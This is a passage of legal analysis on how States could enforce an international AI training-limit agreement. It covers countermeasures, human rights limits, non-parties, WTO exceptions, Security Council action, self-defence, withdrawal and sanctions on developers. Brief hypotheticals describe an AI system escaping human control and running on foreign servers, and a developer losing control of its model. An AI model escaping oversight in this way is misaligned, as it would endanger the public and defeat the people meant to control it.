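The Corn Products tribunal took the opposite view, finding that NAFTA gave investors substantive rights separate from those of their home State. *Countermeasures* records its holding that a countermeasure can affect a third party's interests but cannot extinguish its rights, so even a perfectly conducted countermeasure would not have been a defence. The tribunal also rejected the defence because the United States was not a party to the case, and it therefore had no jurisdiction to decide whether the United States had committed the earlier breach that a countermeasure requires.

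The Cargill tribunal also held that a countermeasure against the United States could not excuse a breach of obligations owed to American investors.

| Claimant | Investors' own substantive rights? | Why the defence failed | Damages before interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM and Tate & Lyle (2007) | No, by a majority | Tax meant to protect the sugar industry; disproportionate | About $33.5 million |
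| Corn Products (2008, damages in 2009) | Yes | No effect on investors' rights; earlier US breach not established | $58.386 million |
| Cargill (2009) | Yes | No effect on obligations owed to investors | About $77.3 million |

The Corn Products award covered lost profits in Mexico and some expenses, according to the company in FoodIngredientsFirst's *Corn Products Updates NAFTA Proceedings*. IISD's *Claim by Corn Products International results in a sour result for Mexico* (2009) called it the largest award that any NAFTA investor had won by then. Cargill won a larger one a month later, though that sum also reflected a separate permit requirement for syrup imports. World Grain's *Corn Products receives payment related to NAFTA judgment* reported that Mexico paid Corn Products under an agreement between the two. Mexico also paid ADM and Tate & Lyle their joint award, and failed to persuade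 the Canadian courts to set aside the Cargill award. The three awards total about $169 million before interest.

#### Whether investors have rights of their own

A company could bring a NAFTA claim in its own name, without its government's permission, and keep the damages. This supports the Corn Products tribunal's view. But when a government takes up a national's complaint in the traditional way, the claim belongs to the government, which can settle or drop it.

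On the other hand, the member States wrote NAFTA and could amend it or withdraw from it without asking any investor. The Corn Products view also weakens countermeasures, because large companies are often best placed to persuade a government to change course, and a State that has signed many investment treaties may be unable to target those companies.

The objection seems to me​ more a reason to write investment treaties differently than a reason to read existing ones narrowly.

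Two of the three tribunals recognised that investors have rights of their own, as did Rovine in the third case. Such awards do not bind later tribunals, and other treaties are worded differently, but an official planning an AI countermeasure would be wise to assume that protected investors can sue.

The official should also plan for the possibility that an investment tribunal will refuse to decide whether another State broke the AI agreement, because the defence would then fail even if the breach was real. A formal finding of a breach by the agreement's own council or inspectors would help, but no tribunal has decided whether it could rely on one.

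### Telling an incidental effect from a disguised target

No court has adopted a complete test for distinguishing a measure that harms an outsider incidentally from one that is really aimed at the outsider, but the cases suggest four questions.

- *Whose right does the measure breach?* If an outsider has a right of its own, the acting State needs a separate justification for breaching it. Good intentions towards the outsider do not help.
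- *What is the measure for?* The stated purpose is only a starting point. Mexico said that it wanted the United States to comply, but the ADM tribunal concluded that it wanted to protect its sugar industry. It also helps to ask whether the measure would still put pressure on the responsible State if the outsider escaped unharmed. Germany's contraband list would have achieved very little if neutral ships had escaped it.
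- *How foreseeable was the harm?* Foresight alone does not make a measure unlawful, because anyone who suspends a trade agreement expects some companies to lose business. But if the acting State knew that one particular outsider would bear most of the harm, it will struggle to call the harm incidental.
- *Were there alternatives?* A State that could have applied similar pressure with less harm to outsiders has a weaker case. The Commission's commentary to Article 51 allows the position of other affected States to count when proportionality is assessed.

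If a measure breaches an outsider's right, that can settle the matter without the other three questions. If it does not, those questions still matter, because a measure that is not really meant to make the responsible State comply is not a countermeasure, and so is not excused even towards that State.

#### A foreign-owned laboratory

Suppose the exporting government closes an AI laboratory on its own soil because a company from the responsible State owns it, although the laboratory had no part in the forbidden run. This is close to the sweetener cases. If an investment treaty protects the owner, the owner may have a claim that a countermeasures defence does not defeat, unless the treaty has a security exception that covers the closure. The closure is certain to harm the laboratory, and the exporting government uses that harm to put pressure on the responsible State. The exporting government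 also has an obvious alternative, which is to withhold chips that it owes to the responsible State itself.

The result changes if the laboratory is in the responsible State but its owner comes from a third State. The laboratory may lose its chips in a general embargo, but investment treaties usually protect a company against the State where it has invested, and that State did not impose the embargo. The laboratory's loss is probably incidental unless the exporting government had promised chips to the third State's companies wherever they operate.

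#### A rival developer in the responsible State

An embargo on a whole country may badly hurt a rival there that kept to the training limit. The rival probably has no right under international law to foreign chips, so it is in the same position as the bankrupt companies in the Commission's example, even though its losses are foreseeable.

The responsible State would have a stronger case if the measure looked commercial. For example, an exporting government might restrict every leading developer in that State after a run by only one of them, and keep the restrictions after inspectors had certified that the model was gone. If the exporting government's own developers were meanwhile taking over the restricted developers' customers, the measure would resemble Mexico's tax. The responsible State could then argue that the embargo had never been a countermeasure, or had stopped being one.

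The exporting government could reduce the doubt by letting compliant developers apply for licences. This might weaken the embargo, since a licensed company could pass chips to the offender. Inspecting the chips after delivery would reduce that risk. Governments can also name individual companies on sanctions lists, which have their own rules and ways to challenge a listing in court.

#### A third State that hosts the servers

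Suppose a ministry in the responsible State ordered the run and rented servers for it in another country. That country's regulator took reasonable care and found nothing suspicious, so the country is not responsible for a breach. If the exporting government has promised that country chips, withholding them would be wrongful, even if the embargo might be useful against the ministry.

Disabling the servers remotely would raise the same problem. States disagree about whether a remote operation that does no physical damage violates the sovereignty of the country where the computers are. The United Kingdom, for example, does not accept that a specific rule prohibits such operations. Destroying the chips would violate that country's rights on almost any view, and the *Cysne* award suggests that the ministry's breach would not excuse this. There are further questions about how precisely a government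 can act when the servers have other customers.

It is usually better for the exporting government to send its evidence to the third State and ask it to stop the run. If the third State is a Party and ignores convincing evidence, it may breach its own duty to prevent forbidden training, which would expose it to countermeasures. This process takes time, which is a drawback if the run needs only three days. An agreement could require Parties to act on such a request within hours.

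### The human rights limit

People in the responsible State may have little protection under the rules described so far, because few of them hold rights under trade or investment treaties. Article 50 gives them some protection by including "obligations for the protection of fundamental human rights" among the duties it protects.

The Commission does not list these rights, but it points to those that human rights treaties forbid States to suspend even in an emergency, such as the right to life. It also draws on the wartime ban on starving civilians and the rule in the two main UN human rights covenants that no people may be deprived of its own means of subsistence.

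The commentary also cites a 1997 statement on economic sanctions by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The Committee distinguished between pressure on a country's "governing elite" and suffering inflicted on its most vulnerable people. It said sanctions should always take full account of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which includes rights to food and health. The Committee's statements carry weight but do not bind States.

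An embargo on the specialised chips used to train large models would seldom threaten anyone's life or subsistence. An order covering all computing equipment could do so, for instance by preventing hospitals from repairing scanners or dialysis machines. The risk therefore depends on which equipment the order covers, even if it is called a "chip embargo".

#### Whether the limit reaches people abroad

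The people harmed by a countermeasure usually live outside the territory of the State that takes it, and governments disagree about how far a State's human rights obligations extend beyond its territory. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a State must protect people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States has long read this to mean that a person must meet both conditions. The International Court of Justice, however, found in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory that the Covenant also covers what a State does abroad in the exercise of its jurisdiction.

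A government that refuses to export parts to a country does not occupy it, and the refusal seems unlikely to bring people there within that government's jurisdiction under the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Banković* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights held that even people killed in a NATO airstrike on a Belgrade television station were not within the jurisdiction of the States that carried it out. The UN Human Rights Committee has since gone further for the right to life. It said in 2018 that a State's duties extend to people abroad whose lives its activities affect in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". That test might cover a patient who died because a dialysis part was unavailable, but several governments reject it.

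The wording of Article 50 can be read either way. It preserves "obligations", which suggests that it adds nothing where a State had no obligation already. But countermeasures mostly cause harm abroad, so on this reading the clause would protect very few of those affected. The Commission used the 1997 statement, which concerns civilians in the targeted country, and this suggests that it had them in mind. The narrower reading fits the text better, but the wider one fits the clause's purpose.

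A government can avoid most of the dispute by exempting medical and other essential goods, if the exemption works in practice. In October 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to remove obstacles to exports of medicine, food and aircraft safety parts to Iran, and to ensure that licences were granted and payments could go through. American law already contained humanitarian exemptions, but Iran argued that banks were refusing to handle the payments. Exemptions from an AI embargo could fail in the same way, though the Court's order was provisional and was based on a treaty of friendship between the two countries rather than on human rights law.

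### The collective punishment objection

Critics of broad economic measures say that such measures punish a whole population for decisions that most people neither made nor knew about. This objection is especially strong when the violation is a secret training run, because even voters in a democracy could not have opposed a project that their government hid from them. People in a dictatorship could not have voted the government out even if they had known.

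The legal ban on collective punishment applies mainly in war. The Fourth Geneva Convention prohibits collective penalties against the civilians it protects, and a peacetime embargo would not normally fall under it. Those who object to an embargo as collective punishment can still appeal to the law of countermeasures, which allows pressure to secure compliance but not punishment.

Defenders of economic measures reply that some spillover is unavoidable. A State acts through its people and pays for its policies with their taxes, so almost any pressure on it will reach some of them. If every loss to an innocent person made a countermeasure unlawful, a government could use its population to shield a forbidden training run, and other States would have to either tolerate the run or use force. The Commission similarly says that collateral effects "cannot be entirely avoided".

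This reply justifies harm that accompanies pressure on a government. It is less convincing when harm to the population is the means of pressure, as when a government cuts off all trade in the hope that hardship will turn people against their rulers. The proposal for a middle-power coalition that could escalate to full economic isolation comes close to this. Such isolation would be much harder to defend than an embargo on training chips, which slows the AI project that prompted it even if nobody outside the industry feels the effects.

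The sanctions on Iraq show how hard it can be to judge an embargo's effects on civilians. The Security Council imposed an almost complete trade embargo in 1990, and concern about civilians helped persuade it to use narrower sanctions in later crises. Researchers later concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated a 1999 survey behind a widely quoted estimate of half a million additional child deaths. The hardship was real, but the government had a motive to exaggerate it and controlled much of the evidence. An AI agreement that allowed broad embargoes would need independent monitors in the affected country who could recommend exemptions while the embargo was in force.

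## Measures against States that never joined or have withdrawn

Monitors of this kind can enter a country only if its government consents or the Security Council orders it to admit them, and a State that never joined the AI agreement has not consented to any of its terms. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third State, meaning one that is not a party, without its consent. Under Article 35, a third State takes on an obligation only by accepting it expressly and in writing. A government therefore does not accept a training limit by staying silent or by buying chips from States that have accepted that limit.

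A non-party breaks no promise to the Parties if a company in its territory trains a model above 10²⁴ FLOP, even if its government ordered the run. Similarly, India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the Security Council condemned the tests but other States could not accuse them of breaching the NPT.

Article I of the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is worded as if it could bind non-parties. It would allow only Parties to own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The Parties can promise one another not to sell such chips to a non-party, but they cannot take away its right to use the chips it already has.

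Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a government that has signed the agreement but not ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join. Ordering a very large training run might breach that duty, but turning away an inspector probably would not.

### Obligations outside the agreement

The Parties can take countermeasures against a non-party only if it has broken an obligation other than the agreement itself. The clearest such obligation would be a written promise. For example, an exporting government could refuse to release chips until the importing government promised that nobody would use them for a run above the limit. If the importing government broke that promise, the exporter could take countermeasures, but the other Parties could not rely on a promise made only to the exporter.

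A training limit might also become customary international law, which can bind States outside the agreement. For that to happen, States must widely follow the limit because they believe the law requires it. A State that consistently objects while the rule is forming can avoid being bound by it, and the governments most eager to train large models would probably object.

States already have a duty to prevent cross-border harm. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for damage that fumes from a private smelter had done to land in the United States. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing such harm cover a low probability of disaster as well as a high probability of significant harm.

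That wording seems to fit the fear behind an AI agreement. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. But the survey question concerned AI far more capable than today's, so it is weak evidence that a particular run of 10²⁴ FLOP is dangerous.

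The Commission also limited its articles to harm with physical consequences. A training run has no physical consequences abroad, so a complaining government would have to argue that the finished model might cause physical damage later, perhaps by attacking a power grid. No international court has applied the duty to AI training.

Even if the duty applies, it requires reasonable precautions, not compliance with the agreement's FLOP threshold. A non-party might satisfy it by assessing the risk, consulting its neighbours and securing the model against theft. Other States could use countermeasures to induce it to take those precautions, but they could demand an end to the training only if no precaution would be enough.

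### Pressure that needs no breach

Retorsion is the simplest response to a non-party because it does not require an earlier breach. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that a State need not keep trading with another unless it has promised to. The trade embargo that the United States imposed on Nicaragua in 1985 did not breach the rule against intervening in another State's affairs, but it did breach a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries.

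Withholding membership benefits is another form of lawful pressure. A MIRI post about non-parties proposes that members share computing clusters for socially useful AI and that wealthier members help poorer ones with technical support and monitoring costs. Members can deny these benefits to a State that has not joined because they never promised them to it. The same freedom means that a cautious non-party can face retorsion from other States even if nobody on its territory is training AI.

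MIRI also wants researchers to know that they risk arrest for forbidden work even if they move to a non-party. A State may apply its criminal law to its own citizens abroad, but its police cannot arrest them on another State's territory without that State's consent. The police would have to wait until the researcher travelled or the non-party agreed to extradition. A Party would find it much harder to justify prosecuting a citizen of the non-party who had only worked there.

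### Chip embargoes and the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best precedent for limits on trade with non-parties. Under Article 4, Parties had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. A producer could therefore gain little by moving to a country outside the treaty. Every UN member eventually joined, though the trade limits were only one reason, since the Protocol also gave poorer countries money and extra time to comply.

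Under an exception in Article 4, parties may trade with a non-party if they determine at a meeting that it fully complies with the Protocol's controls and it has submitted data to prove this. Its companies can then keep trading with parties even though their government has not joined.

Article VI of the MIRI draft contains no comparable exception. It sets a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips between Parties and a presumption of denial for sales to non-parties. The presumption of denial also covers the machines that make AI chips. Exports of other advanced chips from a Party to a non-party need authorisation too, which could affect makers of phones or cars, depending on which chips count as advanced. A non-party that kept to the training limit and invited inspectors could still ask for chips, but it would have no assurance of getting them.

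Under the draft, a non-party's companies could still rent chips in Party countries, because the agreement's technical body would monitor their use of the chips. Scher and colleagues mention banning this remote access as a possible further step, along with banning the use of Parties' AI models through an API. A ban on remote access would prevent forbidden training on rented chips that the monitors had failed to detect, but it would also take computing power from universities and hospitals uninvolved in such training.

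MIRI expects an embargo to work because few companies can make AI chips. South Korean and American firms, for example, dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, an essential component. MIRI also expects a non-party's existing stock to shrink as its chips wear out and become obsolete.

This could take years. On the assumptions used earlier, a non-party with 1,000 H100s needs about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would still have about 590 after five years and could reach the limit in about 49 days. An embargo would therefore be better at preventing much larger projects than at enforcing a limit as low as MIRI's.

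### The WTO security exception

The AI agreement would not release a Party from its trade commitments to a non-party. Article 30 of the Vienna Convention provides that if one State has joined two treaties and another has joined only one of them, the treaty they share governs their relations. If the Party and the non-party are both WTO members, a chip embargo that would otherwise break WTO rules therefore needs to fall under an exception in those rules.

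Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Governments have long disagreed about how far a dispute panel may review a member's use of this exception. The United States maintains that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies.

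A WTO panel interpreted the security exception for the first time in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), after Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel decided for itself that an emergency existed, but let Russia define its own security interests, provided it did so in good faith. It also required at least a plausible connection between those interests and the restrictions, and found that there was one. The panel considered blame for the emergency irrelevant.

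Later panels were less accommodating. In 2020, a panel found that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency that could justify barring Saudi lawyers from acting for a Qatari broadcaster. But it found that the emergency did not justify Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a television pirate, because that failure had no plausible connection to the country's security. In December 2022, panels ruled that a worldwide glut of steel and aluminium was not an emergency that could justify US tariffs. Another panel ruled against a US requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese, because relations had not come close to breaking down.

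By analogy, an embargo would be easiest to defend if the non-party was racing to build superintelligence while other governments threatened to stop it. Applying Article VI to a non-party that trained no large models and had normal relations with the Parties would be much harder to defend. A government might instead rely on the exception's provision for military supplies, but that would suit chips bound for a defence ministry better than chips bound for a weather service.

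GATT also has a general exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health, but these measures must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries in the same position. In the *US – Shrimp* dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against an American import ban in 1998, partly because the United States had required other countries to adopt essentially the same rules for protecting sea turtles. In 2001, the Appellate Body accepted a revised ban that allowed imports from countries with comparably effective programmes. An AI embargo would be easier to defend if it similarly exempted non-parties whose own laws limited training effectively.

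Separate WTO rules cover services, and they restrict barriers to foreign services more clearly than refusals to supply services abroad. A ban on renting chips to customers in a non-party might therefore break no WTO commitment, but MIRI's proposed ban on importing AI services from non-parties might break one. The services agreement has a security exception much like GATT's.

A non-party that won a WTO case might get no practical benefit. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing it. The United States did this with the steel, aluminium and Hong Kong rulings. China filed a WTO complaint against US chip export controls in December 2022, but no panel has ruled on it.

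### Orders from the Security Council

The Security Council can impose obligations on a State outside the agreement because that State accepted the Council's powers when it joined the UN. Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over other treaties, and GATT has an exception for members carrying out their Charter duties to maintain peace and security. If the Council ordered a chip embargo, the exporting governments would therefore not need to prove an emergency to a WTO panel.

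Resolution 1718 shows how the Council can act against a State that has left a treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Five days later the Council unanimously ordered it to abandon its nuclear weapons and restricted its trade in arms and other goods. The duty to disarm came from the Charter, so it applied even if North Korea had validly left the NPT.

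The Council can also set rules for every State. Resolution 1540 (2004) requires all States to prohibit terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require them to criminalise AI training above a set limit. Critics of resolution 1540 objected that fifteen governments should not legislate for the rest of the world, and an AI resolution would face the same objection.

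If the United States and China both supported the AI limit, and the other permanent members did not object, the UN Security Council could impose it on non-parties almost anywhere. If either country stayed outside the agreement, it could veto measures against itself, because the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions.

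The restoration of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 shows how the Council can arrange in advance that a veto will not block sanctions. When it lifted the sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal, it provided that they would return 30 days after a participant in the deal complained of serious non-performance, unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that resolution, but the sanctions would then return. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes on 19 September, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

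An AI resolution could use the same design by approving sanctions in advance and suspending them while a State complied. Russia and China accepted this arrangement for Iran, but they and the United States would probably not accept automatic sanctions on their own companies. Even if automatic sanctions can survive a veto, large economies still have to apply them. Russia and China rejected the European complaint and denied that the sanctions on Iran had returned.

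### Necessity

Necessity is a last-resort excuse that does not depend on any wrong by the other State, so in principle a government could use it against a non-party. Under Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the government must show that:

- it faces a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest;
- breaking its obligation is the only way to protect that interest;
- the act does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other State or of the international community;
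- it did not contribute to the danger;
- the obligation it is breaking does not rule out the excuse.

The International Law Commission's examples include the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. After attempts to save the ship failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. The danger was visible, and no State protested.

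Hungary had less success with the same excuse in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*. It argued that it had abandoned its share of the dams to protect the environment and Budapest's water supply. The Court accepted that these were essential interests, but found the dangers too uncertain and noted that Hungary had other ways to deal with them. It added that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable.

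Suppose a government remotely pauses a training run in a non-party State for two days, after promising that State not to interfere with its computer networks. If the run is only slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP, a plea of necessity would almost certainly fail, because developers passed that scale years ago without a catastrophe. The plea would be more plausible for a far larger run if tests showed that the developer was losing control of the model and the non-party had ignored repeated warnings. Even then, the government would need to show that it had no lawful way to stop the danger.

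The requirement not to have contributed would be awkward for the leading AI powers, because the non-party might have built its model with methods that American or Chinese companies had published, on chips that a Party had sold it. The Commission disqualifies a State only if its contribution was substantial, so old research papers might not count, but a recent sale of the chips used for the training run might.

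A government that relied on necessity might also owe compensation to the non-party. Necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, and most lawyers consider the ban on aggressive force to be one. Bombing the non-party's data centre would therefore need a different justification.

### Force and self-defence

The MIRI draft and the middle-power proposal both seek that justification in self-defence. The MIRI draft cites the scale and speed of the threat, while the middle-power proposal treats the most dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack.

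Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another State. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. On a strict reading, a State must wait until an attack has begun.

Many governments accept that a State may use force in self-defence slightly before an attack begins. They often cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 2004, a panel advising the UN Secretary-General also accepted self-defence against an imminent attack, but said that States should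 take more distant threats to the Security Council.

On a looser view, the test is whether a State has reached its last chance to stop an attack, even if the attack is some way off. This is probably the best argument for the drafts. If a model could give its owner a decisive advantage as soon as training ended, other States might have only the last few days of the run in which to act.

Israel used similar reasoning when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. It said it had to strike before the reactor started up, because a later strike would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

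Training an AI model is even harder to present as an attack than building a reactor, which may produce material for a bomb. The developer may intend to sell its model to offices and hospitals. If the model escaped control and killed people, no State would have chosen to attack another. A claim of self-defence would be more credible with evidence that the non-party planned to use the model against a particular country.

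*Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus Ad Bellum Necessity* argues that if AI systems helped governments judge when force was necessary, some attacks that lawyers now call pre-emptive might count as anticipatory, the category with more legal support. This argument concerns AI that advises the defending State. Better forecasts might show that an attack was coming, but they would not make training a model an armed attack.

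Scher and colleagues cite several attacks on weapons programmes as precedents, including the Stuxnet cyber operation against Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These attacks show that governments are willing to use force against such programmes, but not that doing so was lawful. Iran was a party to the NPT, so it is a poor example of a State that never accepted the rules.

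*What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the conflict between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026. Gupta calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. The strikes took place during an existing conflict, so they are weak support for starting one over a training run.

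#### Why the Parties cannot authorise the attack

The main objection to both drafts is that their members cannot authorise force against a State that has not agreed to it. Under the MIRI draft, Parties promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation. This might prevent one Party from complaining about another's attack, but it cannot take away a non-party's rights under the UN Charter. The Charter overrides a conflicting treaty, and a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void.

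A large coalition could try to change the law over time. If nearly every UN member came to accept that building superintelligence was an armed attack, their agreement might support a new reading of Article 51. The middle-power agreement could take effect with far less support. Its members could state their view of the law, but other States would remain free to reject that view.

Supporters might reply that no State should have to wait for human extinction because a treaty was worded badly. In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave some weight to a State's survival when it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence. But the Court was discussing the weapons a State might use in self-defence, not whether it could strike before an attack. A government convinced that extinction was near might bomb the data centre regardless of the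 law. The attack would still be unlawful, though other governments might decline to punish it.

*Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* (Future of Citizenship, 2026) examines the international law on using force to stop rogue AI. If an AI system escaped human control and ran on servers in a non-party State, that State's government might want it stopped as much as any other government would. It could shut down the servers or invite another State to help, and its consent would remove most of the legal difficulty. If it refused, some governments would claim a right to use force on the ground that it was unwilling or unable to stop an attack from its territory. Other governments reject that doctrine, and those that accept it would still need to show that the AI system was carrying out or about to carry out an armed attack.

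### Leaving the agreement

A State that withdraws may still be responsible for breaches it committed as a member. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal ends the duty to keep performing the treaty but does not cancel obligations that have already arisen. If a Party allowed a forbidden training run in March and withdrew in December, other States could still seek deletion of the model, and could take countermeasures if that State refused. A run that began after the withdrawal took effect would not breach the agreement.

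Article XV of the MIRI draft allows a Party to leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. During that year it must move its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment out of the country to places the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they readily found in earlier treaties.

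A State that wants to train a forbidden model has little reason to surrender its chips before it withdraws. But if it announced its withdrawal and kept them, it would breach the agreement while still a member. Other Parties could take countermeasures at once and continue them after it left, until it handed over or disabled the chips. The State therefore could not lawfully keep the chips by withdrawing, though the other Parties may still struggle to make it comply.

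North Korea's exit from the NPT shows how a State can exploit a notice period. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended the announcement in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that it needed only one more day to leave. Many States doubted that this was valid, but NPT members never agreed on North Korea's status. An AI agreement could prevent this by making a suspended notice lapse, so that a State would have to restart the 12-month notice period.

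Article XV also declares that a State remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. Scher and colleagues cite resolution 1718 as a precedent, but in that resolution the Security Council imposed sanctions and did not authorise individual States to use force. A State can allow foreign forces to operate on its territory, but most lawyers believe it can later revoke that permission. A former Party could plausibly argue that it revoked its permission by leaving.

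Scher and colleagues suggest technical measures, similar to the hardware keys discussed earlier, that would make leaving the agreement harder. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or new chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Members could also place important computing facilities in third countries, which could seize them if the owner's State withdrew.

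Expiring approvals would be the easiest of these measures to defend if every member agreed in advance that its approvals would end when its membership did. The other Parties would then be withholding something they no longer owed, and they would not have to enter the departing State's networks. As with the hardware keys, bystanders who relied on the same chips would also lose the use of them, unless the agreement let essential services keep their approvals. These measures could not affect a State that had never joined and had bought its chips before the controls began.

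## Sanctions on companies and individuals

A developer that carries out a forbidden training run may depend on foreign banks, customers and spare parts even if its State never joined the agreement. Another government can cut off the developer's access to these under its own law. No sanctions programme yet penalises a company for exceeding a training limit, so governments would have to adapt existing ones.

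### How a government lists a company

Before a government can add the developer in the opening case to its sanctions list, it needs jurisdiction, a recognised link between the country and the person, property or conduct it wants to control. Money in the country's banks provides such a link, and technology can too. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that US export controls can cover goods made abroad if the manufacturer used American technology, software or equipment.

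Jurisdiction over computing services is less certain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing power because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The bureau's November 2026 rule departs from that advice. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict such remote access (VOA, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*), but it has not become law.

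The government also needs a legal criterion for who may be listed. In the United States, the President declares an emergency over a foreign threat under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 and signs an order with criteria that the Treasury applies. In the EU, the member governments must agree unanimously on both the criteria and the names. At the UN, the Security Council sets criteria in a resolution and usually leaves the names to a committee of all fifteen members, which decides by consensus.

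Existing sanctions criteria are poorly suited to training runs. A 2015 US order on malicious cyber activity might cover a foreign developer whose model attacked an American power grid, but not one that had only trained the model. The EU's 2018 chemical weapons sanctions are a better template. They cover those who make or use such weapons and those who help them, and the EU used them in January 2019 to sanction a Syrian research centre. AI sanctions could similarly cover anyone who carried out, ordered or knowingly supported training above the limit.

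Sanctions require weaker evidence than a criminal conviction. To add a company to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, officials need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company is involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

Even a low standard of evidence can protect a company if a court applies it. In January 2021 the US Defense Department put the phone maker Xiaomi on a list of Chinese military companies, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The department relied mainly on the company's investments in 5G and AI and on an award its founder had received from the Chinese state. A federal judge blocked the listing in March because this was too little evidence, and the department took Xiaomi off the list in May.

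A designation takes effect when the government publishes it or soon afterwards. Governments rarely warn a target before freezing its assets, because the target would move its money. The company can then ask the listing authority to reconsider, or it can go to court. US judges review Treasury listings deferentially and may read classified evidence that the company cannot see. Entity List decisions are harder to challenge because Congress exempted export controls from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. A majority of the responsible officials can add a name to that list, but removing one requires a unanimous vote.

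### Freezes, export bans and criminal penalties

An asset freeze stops the developer from using its property, though the developer still owns it. It also forbids people within the government's jurisdiction to pay or supply the developer. An export ban is narrower. A company on the US Entity List needs a licence to receive goods that US export rules cover, but can still use its bank account. Neither measure requires a conviction, and the government can lift both.

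A criminal penalty punishes a person or company for breaking a law that was already in force, and it requires a trial. In the United States, a wilful breach of sanctions or export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. A breach is wilful, roughly, if the person knew the conduct was unlawful. A 2024 EU directive requires member States to make serious sanctions violations a crime.

An asset freeze is quicker than a prosecution, but it is most useful after a training run, when the developer wants to sell the model or build a larger cluster. Police in the host State could stop the run itself if that State's law made the training a crime.

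### Possible targets

The less closely a target is linked to the breach, the weaker the case for penalising it, but the law does not follow this principle closely. The table lists the main options under current rules. Most of the US asset freezes and all the EU and UN measures would require new criteria for AI training.

| Target | Link to the breach | United States | EU | UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
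| Violating developer | Carried out the run | Entity List; asset freeze under a suitable order | Asset freeze | Asset freeze, if a resolution provides for one |
| Its managers | Ordered or approved the run | Asset freeze and visa ban | Asset freeze and travel ban, based on their own role | Asset freeze and travel ban |
| Companies it owns | Belong to the developer | Automatic freeze at 50 percent ownership | Freeze through ownership or control | Freeze of assets that a listed person owns or controls |
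| Knowing supplier | Chose to help | Listing for support; prosecution | Listing for support; prosecution under national law | Listing, if the criteria cover support |
| Unwitting supplier | Helped without knowing | Civil fine; listing under broad criteria | No liability for breaching a freeze without knowledge or reason to suspect | Mostly left to national law |
| Unrelated developer in the same country | None | Export controls; listing under sector-wide criteria | Trade bans; listing if the criteria cover its position | Sector-wide trade bans |

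#### Managers

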